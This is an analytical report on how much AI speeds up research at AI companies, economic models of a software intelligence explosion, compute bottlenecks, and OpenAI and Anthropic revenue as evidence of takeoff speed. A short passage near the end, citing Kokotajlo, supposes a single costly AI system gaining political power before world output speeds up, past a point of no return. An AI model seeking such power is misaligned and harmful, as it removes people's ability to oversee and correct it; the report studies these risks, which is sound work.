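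Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, so measuring it in the first month would have missed most of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories the company had created since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, though the latter estimate is uncertain. AI companies' research code is mostly recent, which may help explain why these companies report larger gains than METR found in mature open-source projects.

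Some of the work moved to reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure misses many defects and outages.

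Larger datasets are less reassuring about quality. *Vibe Coding* cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which analyses software teams' records. Individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

AI can increase coding activity much more than it increases finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. A single release can contain more improvements than before, so the true gain may be larger than 30%. For an AI company, however, the finished product is a better model, and if a similar share of the gain is lost between code and models, even a very large rise in coding would have only a modest effect on progress.

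Outsiders can observe a little of this speedup at an AI company. Epoch AI analysed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed code, the models' estimates for that person's changes added up to more than 24 hours. This method doesn't depend on figures OpenAI chooses to publish, but it measures the effort AI replaced, which can be much greater than the value of the result.

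### From faster code to more research at Anthropic

The largest speed-up Anthropic has published comes from a test it repeats with every model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

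The figure of 52 measures how fast the code ran and doesn't directly measure how fast anyone worked. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not translate into faster training in practice. Engineers have already made the easy improvements to the company's real training code. Even if AI could do this kind of optimisation instantly, a researcher who spent 5% of their time on it would get only about 5% more done. The comparison between models is good evidence that they are getting better at one well-defined task.

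Kwa (2026), whose METR colleagues do not all agree with him, tried to convert Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer into research output. His simplest model is

*U* = *M*^*β*

where *U* is the gain in a researcher's total output, *M* is the increase in code, and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, output rises 2.8 times. Amdahl's law would allow at most a doubling when coding takes half the time, because it assumes people do the same tasks as before. Kwa's model gives some credit for the extra code, but with diminishing returns.

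*U* stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code substitutes for other research work. Kwa attributes this to a mathematical coincidence, because *U* barely depends on substitutability when code volume rises about 7.4 times, but it does at higher volumes. For Anthropic's later figure of more than 45 times as much code, the same equations and range of assumptions give gains of about 3.7 to 12, so the method cannot determine how much uplift the company had by the autumn.

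The estimate also depends on how valuable the code is. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after adjusting for this and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write code because it has become easy or fun. On the other hand, the model includes no speedup from AI outside coding. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

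### The dispute over the fourfold gain

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview is higher than Kwa's estimate, though individual answers varied widely. Anthropic later explained that it had asked 130 people on its research teams about their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude some of the low-value extra work, but it doesn't correct for people misjudging their own speed. If they overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold.

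Greenblatt guessed that AI had sped up Anthropic's research labour much less, by a factor of about 1.55. If he came to believe the factor was really 4, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that matches people at AI research and development from five years to about two and a half.

Greenblatt also disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a fortyfold gain. He thinks labour about five times as fast would be enough, and gives the speed of research as

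*research speed* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is the speed of labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments, both relative to today. If labour becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster labour does not speed up. Overall progress therefore becomes about 1.75 times as fast, and a doubling requires labour to be 5.3 times as fast.

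Greenblatt also thinks the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires labour to be about eight times faster. The table treats all three conversions as simple powers of labour speed.

| Source of the conversion | Labour speed that doubles progress | Implied exponent | Progress if labour were 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 0.19 | 2.4 times |
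| AI Futures Project | About 8 times | 0.33 | 4.6 times |
| Greenblatt | About 5 times | 0.43 | 7.3 times |

The last column shows why the exponent matters more for takeoff than the current level of uplift. If Anthropic is right, a company whose AI makes labour a hundred times faster would improve its models only 2.4 times as fast without more computing power, which fits a slow takeoff. Greenblatt's conversion leaves much more room for a fast one. These are rough extrapolations, and he warns that his formula may fail once labour is more than about 30 times as fast.

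How heavily research depends on computing power explains much of the gap. Greenblatt finds it somewhat plausible that the exponent in his formula, 0.55, should be as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. Doubling progress would take labour 3.7 times as fast at 0.7 and 21 times as fast at 0.3. Anthropic's fortyfold figure would need an exponent of about 0.25, just below that range.

Anthropic and Greenblatt may also mean different things by uplift. Suppose Greenblatt is right that labour was 1.55 times as fast when staff reported a fourfold gain. If the two measures kept rising together in the same way, a fortyfold gain in the survey would correspond to labour only about 3.2 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate would then be no more cautious than Greenblatt's. He accepts that Anthropic might be describing when the gain reported in its survey would reach 40, but the company hasn't published enough about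 the survey or its model for outsiders to tell.

METR's November investigation at Anthropic allows a rough test of the two conversions. If AI caused 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would have required labour to become about 3.5 times as fast on Greenblatt's conversion, and about 18 times as fast on Anthropic's. The higher figure is hard to believe when staff had reported a fourfold gain in March. This counts against Anthropic's conversion, but not decisively, because the 18 falls to 6 at the low end of METR's interval for the speed-up, and METR considered its 80% figure very uncertain.

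More computing power could speed up research at the same time. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold in two years while its researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research would go about five times as fast. Only a factor of two would come from AI's help, so a threshold based on AI's contribution alone could greatly understate how fast research was moving.

### Measurements that could settle the conversion

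To work out the exponent, researchers need to know both how fast labour is and how it affects progress. Better surveys would help them measure labour speed. Greenblatt would most like to hear from employees who understand exactly what the question means, even if they are not a representative sample. METR recommends asking managers about the value their staff produce instead of asking individuals how fast they feel. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that outside organisations design the surveys and supply time-tracking software, so results from different companies are easier to compare.

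Even a careful definition leaves some ambiguity. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that people working at four times normal speed without AI would still find code laborious to write, so they would choose different work from people who have AI. Staff would therefore have to compare two quite different mixes of output.

Anthropic could narrow this down with a few weeks of time records. In Kwa's model, an eightfold rise in code could mean that researchers now spend 17% of their time coding if code is a poor substitute for other work, or 83% if it is a good one. Anthropic could also ask experienced engineers to review a random sample of AI-written changes and say how many they would have thought worth making by hand.

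None of this would show how strongly progress responds to faster labour. A company could test that by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power while keeping their staff and AI tools the same. Under Greenblatt's formula, a team with twice as much computing power should make progress about 37% faster. If the exponent on labour were 0.25, as Anthropic's fortyfold estimate requires, and the exponent on computing power were 0.75, the team should be about 68% faster. Research results vary so much that comparing a few teams over a few months might not show which figure is closer, but a large company could repeat the comparison across many projects.

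## Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

AI that makes researchers faster raises the pace of AI progress, but the pace will keep rising only if better AI keeps speeding up research further. In a fast takeoff driven by software, each improvement speeds up research enough for the next one to arrive sooner. Most arguments that this could happen rely on a growth model from economics, in which the outcome depends on the returns to research effort (*r*). Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides.

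### The growth model

Chan and colleagues write the model as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *E* is effective research labour, the total useful research work that people and AI systems do. The exponent *λ* sets how strongly extra labour speeds up progress at a given moment. If *λ* is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress, but *λ* is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

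With a fixed amount of labour, each doubling of *A* divides its growth rate by 2^*β*. This matches experience in fields from agriculture to computer hardware, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Full automation changes this, because better software then also supplies more labour. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ* because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^*β* because ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

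The proportional link between *E* and *A* is natural when software needs less computing power to run, but less obvious when it gets smarter. Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, and call this "potentially questionable". A huge number of mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one, in which case the assumption understates the value of gains in capability.

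### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues' example of automated research, in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, comes from this model. They use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which are averages across three areas of AI research. Doubling *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01, a net increase of 1.31 times. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, because 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is about 10. The 4.5 months for the first doubling come from recent estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and rounding up to nine doublings gives

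4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The same formula puts an infinite number of doublings within 19 months, which is impossible. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and chips have a maximum speed, so the model is at best a guide to the early part of an explosion.

The result is very sensitive to *r*. The table keeps *β* at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

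| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | Never | – |
| 1.0 | The same | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 months | About 90,000-fold |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 24% shorter | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 months | About 13-fold |

The last column matters because software can't improve forever on the same chips, and *r* has to fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. A tenfold speed-up needs only a modest improvement in software if *r* is 1.9, but if *r* is 1.2, software would first have to become tens of thousands of times better and might reach those limits before then. An *r* slightly above 1 is therefore enough for progress to accelerate, but may not be enough for a fast takeoff.

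Two other choices affect the 17-month figure. A *λ* of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is odd if they sometimes duplicate work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, caps *λ* at 1. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

On the other hand, the example starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) a day. In one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run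 than today's models. If so, progress could speed up sharply before the feedback loop had completed a single round.

### How well researchers know *r*

During a period of steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, *r* is 1. If efficiency triples while inputs double, *r* is about 1.6.

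Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three areas, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The table shows the two estimates for which Tadepalli lists central values, along with his own estimate and one for computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

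| Basis of the estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Cost of running AI, pooled with training estimates (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Language models are the most relevant area and have the highest estimated *r*. But Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. If they defined a field too narrowly, they missed researchers elsewhere who contributed to it, and the estimate is wrong unless the number of missed researchers grew at the same rate as the number counted. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including these would raise *r*.

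The growth of computing power over the same period is a more serious problem, because some software advances help only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while those independent of scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. At the scale-independent rate, *r* would be around 0.1.

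That figure is probably too pessimistic about a future with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that companies were expecting ever larger training runs, so they may have developed methods that work best at large scale. Researchers who knew they would get no more chips would look for different improvements. Historical data can't show how many they would find, because no leading company has had to work with a fixed stock of chips.

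Tadepalli's estimate comes closest to what the model needs, because the cost of running an AI system determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. His main source found that better software cut the computing power needed for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 a year (interval 1.5 to 6.8). After pooling this with estimates of training efficiency, he estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. These rates cover different periods, and they are so close that a small error in either would move *r* across the threshold.

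### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of it could stop the acceleration even if *r* is above 1 for labour alone. This depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, more labour can keep raising output even when computing power is fixed, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output.

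Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which *σ* is about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster than today. That is still a year of progress at today's rate every 12 days, so a ceiling doesn't necessarily rule out a fast takeoff. But the ceiling drops quickly as *σ* falls. If labour and computing power start with equal weight in the same formula, the maximum speed-up is fourfold when *σ* is 0.67 and twofold when *σ* is 0.5.

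Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from how much computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per researcher between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies responded by using much more of it per researcher, the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu put *σ* at 2.58 from this response, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

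They then repeated the analysis, counting the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even as chips got cheaper. This time *σ* was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The outcome therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

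The data are too weak to settle this. They cover only 27 company-years and include no direct figures for research computing, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was always a third of what companies used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on final training runs, which implies that experiments used nine times as much as training, not a third. An error of this size would not change *σ* if it were the same every year. But if the ratio changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

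A *σ* of exactly 1 falls between the two results, and even that could stop the loop. Under this assumption, Ho and Whitfill give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research. AI labour can then multiply only the remaining third, which divides the effective returns by about three and puts them below 1.

Experiments may not have to keep growing, because researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and the only way to find out may be to train the large one.

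### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Companies have responded by relying more on reinforcement learning. This works well for AI research, because a program can often check whether a change sped up training, but less well for biology, where checking may require a slow laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore make takeoff look fast inside AI companies but slow elsewhere, because AI would get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a narrow acceleration.

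Tasks that AI can't do are a more general obstacle. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the whole economy, including better chips and the extra investment that growth pays for. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of work elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. According to their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. But the 13% figure assumes that the remaining human tasks never become a bottleneck, and they consider this unrealistic. They find that explosive growth is still possible with bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which research tasks AI will take longest to automate.

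Progress could also come in short bursts. Suppose AI is very good at improving the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already achieves half of the chips' theoretical speed, AI can at most double the code's speed. The company's progress would accelerate suddenly, then slow once the easy gains were gone. Observers could easily mistake the start of such a burst for the start of an intelligence explosion.

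A METR test from July, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, found this pattern on a small scale. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest where people had already made many improvements. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but gained almost nothing more once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. This is evidence against assuming that twice as many AI researchers provide twice the research labour, at least for current models. However, the test covered only one task, and the curve of the agents' gains against spending comes from a single run.

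Long training runs limit how often the loop can repeat. A large run can take three months or more, and the AIs doing the research don't get smarter until a better model is ready. In the 17-month example, the third doubling of software already takes less than three months. If the AIs could improve only once every three months, when a new model finished training, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years with the same *λ* and *β*. Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions argues more generally that growth can't become infinite at a fixed date unless the time for each round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

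Companies can shorten each round of improvement by updating an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much time either can save. Training time will probably slow an explosion rather than prevent one, since each round can still bring a larger improvement than the last.

### Self-sustaining acceleration before full automation

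The basic model begins when AI does all of the research, so it can't show whether today's feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would speed up on its own if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it does not require full automation. It is a stricter test than a rise in the pace of progress, because a company whose progress doubles in speed may still slow down again if it stops buying chips and hiring.

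Their condition follows one trip around the loop and multiplies three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
- how much research effort grows for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- how many ECI points a given growth in efficiency adds

One analysis sets the return on research effort at 1, meaning that doubling the effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. In its estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's whole research effort about 15% more productive.

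The estimate for recent years is lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose by about 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The true figure for the period is probably well below 9%. Combining Kwa's lower estimate of a 2.5-fold gain with Greenblatt's formula for how labour affects research speed gives about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. Greenblatt's own guess of a 1.55-fold gain gives about 1.5%, a tenth of what it needs. Ramez Naam similarly estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

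However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain came from the latest eight points, each added about 19%, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite the same calculation, so their statement is not separate evidence.

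Tadepalli also studies the period before full automation, and finds that AI has to improve quickly in two ways. It has to take over the remaining human tasks, or those tasks will hold back progress. It also has to become cheaper to run, or the company will spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. His measure of returns has to exceed 1 for both. It is 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for cheaper AI, as shown in the table above.

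The higher figure depends on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, and that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real research. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The first assumption is generous to AI, because some short tasks, such as deciding whether to believe a surprising result, may stay difficult for a long time.

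When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out computing power for experiments, which would lower the share, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could raise it. The more useful result is that cheaper AI was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of cases. If that is right, a fall in the cost of running equally good AI is stronger evidence of a fast takeoff than another jump in time horizons.

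### What spending inside the companies could show

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation lacks a number for how strongly research effort responds to better AI. They suggest estimating it from the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI systems that do research, rather than on paying people or running experiments. A company that spends its money well will put more into whatever adds most to its research, so the share indicates how much AI labour matters to that research.

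They multiply this share by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the current one, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. The result has to reach about 0.15 for the loop to sustain itself, so a company would need to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. If the share were 10%, the loop would be five to ten times too weak. These percentages are rough because the factor combines two older studies of different models and tasks, but analysts can still watch whether companies' spending approaches them.

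No company publishes the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in July that this share had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to most of the total. Those possibilities have very different implications, so the current percentage would be much more informative than the growth rate.

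How companies split their spending between AI labour and experiments could also show whether computing power for experiments is becoming the bottleneck. If AI labour gets much cheaper and can replace experiments, companies will buy so much more of it that its share of the budget rises. If it can't replace them, companies will soon have more ideas than they can test and will shift money towards experiments. Growing spending on AI labour alongside a falling share for experiments would therefore favour a fast takeoff. The two often run on the same chips, so companies can move computing power between them quickly, and the split should respond to cheaper AI labour within months.

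Records of experiments would help settle the question that Whitfill and Wu's two results leave open. A company could list the changes it adopted for each new model and the size of the largest experiment it needed to approve each change. If those experiments grow as fast as the final training runs, a fixed stock of chips will hold back AI researchers. If they stay the same size while the models grow, labour can do more of the work. The company should also include ideas that passed small tests but failed at full scale, because a list of only the successes would make small experiments look more reliable than they are.

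Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be guesses, but if managers say that twice the researchers would add little without more chips, that would suggest that a lack of chips will soon limit what AI labour can add too. Companies could also run trials that give teams different amounts of AI labour, which is cheaper than reassigning people.

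Better figures on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would reduce the uncertainty most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this rate and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Outsiders can estimate the rate from the prices of models that anyone can download and run, but the companies' best internal models may be improving at a different rate.

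Faster efficiency growth is a sign of self-sustaining acceleration only if research inputs have not also grown faster. The simplest measure of those inputs would be total research spending, adjusted for changes in prices. That adjustment is difficult because computing power keeps getting cheaper while researchers' pay does not, and no standard price index covers both. A company would therefore have to publish how it divides its spending between the two, as well as the total, before anyone could tell how much its research inputs had grown.

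## Revenue, adoption and the wider economy

AI companies publish much more about what they earn than about how they spend their research budgets. Paul Christiano, who defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output, predicted that in a slow takeoff general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, with world output doubling within a year. They would earn much less by that point in a fast takeoff, so low revenue just before explosive growth would be a sign of one.

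### What revenue can show about takeoff speed

Christiano applied this when general AI systems earned about $1 billion a year. He supposed that under a fast takeoff, revenue just before growth explodes could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Each step that revenue passes without a takeoff eliminates a sixth of the original fast-takeoff cases. At $1 billion, revenue had passed two steps, so the evidence favoured slow takeoff by 1.5 to 1. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn about $131 billion a year, just over four steps up the range, and the same method favours slow takeoff by 3.2 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would now put slow takeoff at 76%.

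That result depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal steps. A researcher who expected a fast takeoff objected that his view implied nothing about what weaker AI would earn. He thought it had long been obvious that AI could earn billions without being close to general intelligence, since translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year. If every fast-takeoff case lies above $1 trillion, today's revenue doesn't change the odds. Christiano replied that anyone who believes this should explain why AI could have an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. The objection will get harder to defend as revenue grows. Still, 3.2 is probably too high, because AI would also be profitable before the steep but continuous takeoff that Davidson describes.

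Rising revenue is also evidence only for a slow takeoff, and low revenue can't be used as evidence for a fast one in advance, because nobody can know that revenue was low "just before" a takeoff until the takeoff has begun. Comparing revenue with the automation of AI research avoids this problem. If AI did nearly all AI research while still earning only a few hundred billion dollars a year, that would be strong evidence for a fast takeoff, and it might arrive early enough to act on.

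Daniel Kokotajlo replies that the point of no return could easily come before world output speeds up. He cares most about this point, after which people can do little to reduce the risks from AI. Accelerating the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, plus years of building factories and designing products. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could gain political power much sooner. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it. Kokotajlo compares this with European colonial expansion. European powers controlled most of the Americas and the world's oceans by 1700, but world output didn't begin to grow much faster until around 1850.

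These examples show that output *could* stay on trend until it is too late, but not that this is likely. They are a good reason not to wait for output statistics, but a weaker reason not to track AI companies' revenue. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew by about $100 billion in the first ten months of 2026. That is less than a thousandth of world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025 according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue can therefore move years before output does. But a takeoff would not show up in either measure if companies hoarded their best systems, because they would earn less from those systems just as the systems became most important.

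### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Companies usually calculate a run rate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI instead adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

| Date | Company | Run rate | Who gave the figure |
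|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | $6 billion | Company |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | $4 billion | Press report |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion | Company |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | About $9 billion | Company |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Over $30 billion | Company |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over $47 billion | Company |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | One unnamed person |
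| August 2026 | OpenAI | $40 billion | Leaked internal message |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | Close to $50 billion | Company |
| End of September 2026 | Anthropic | About $71 billion | Company, in its stock-market filing |
| End of October 2026 | Anthropic | About $81 billion | Company, in its stock-market filing |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion | Unnamed people |

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the company's figures for 2024, 2025 and September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) attributes OpenAI's $40 billion to a message from its co-founder Greg Brockman. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's $4 billion, and Willison collected Anthropic's statements up to May. Anthropic's $65 billion comes from a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).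 NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives Anthropic's two latest figures, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* traces them to the company's filing. These two figures are the most trustworthy in the table because US securities law makes a company liable for false statements in such a filing.

In September several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion, but the figure comparable with its earlier ones was $20 billion lower. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion was an attempt to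 restate OpenAI's revenue for investors using Anthropic's method. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* describes documents shared with OpenAI's backers that give the lower figure.

The sum of $131 billion therefore mixes two methods. Counting OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method would raise the sum to about $150 billion. Counting Anthropic's sales by OpenAI's method would lower it. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies, and that Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue on sales, marketing and distribution partnerships. Even if all of that spending went to the cloud companies, subtracting it would lower Anthropic's $81 billion only to about $66 billion.

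Booked revenue is a useful check on run rates. Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable*. That is about $67 billion a year, which falls between its run rates for July and September. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. That is $40 billion a year, which fits a run rate that rose to about $50 billion by the end of the quarter.

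Quarterly figures also show a slowdown that yearly figures don't show. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 45% in the third. Its yearly revenue went from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It took in another $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If monthly sales stay at October's level, the total for 2026 will be about $53 billion, nearly twelve times the 2025 total, and annual growth will be about as fast as in 2025.

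### How far away $10 trillion is

Revenue has to grow 76-fold, from $131 billion to $10 trillion a year, to reach the top of Christiano's range for fast takeoff. How long that takes depends on which growth rate continues.

| Annual growth | Basis | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Roughly Anthropic's yearly growth since 2023 | 1.9 |
| 4.5-fold | Both companies' growth in the third quarter, continued for a year | 2.9 |
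| Threefold | A further slowdown | 3.9 |
| 2.6-fold | October 2026, with OpenAI flat | 4.5 |

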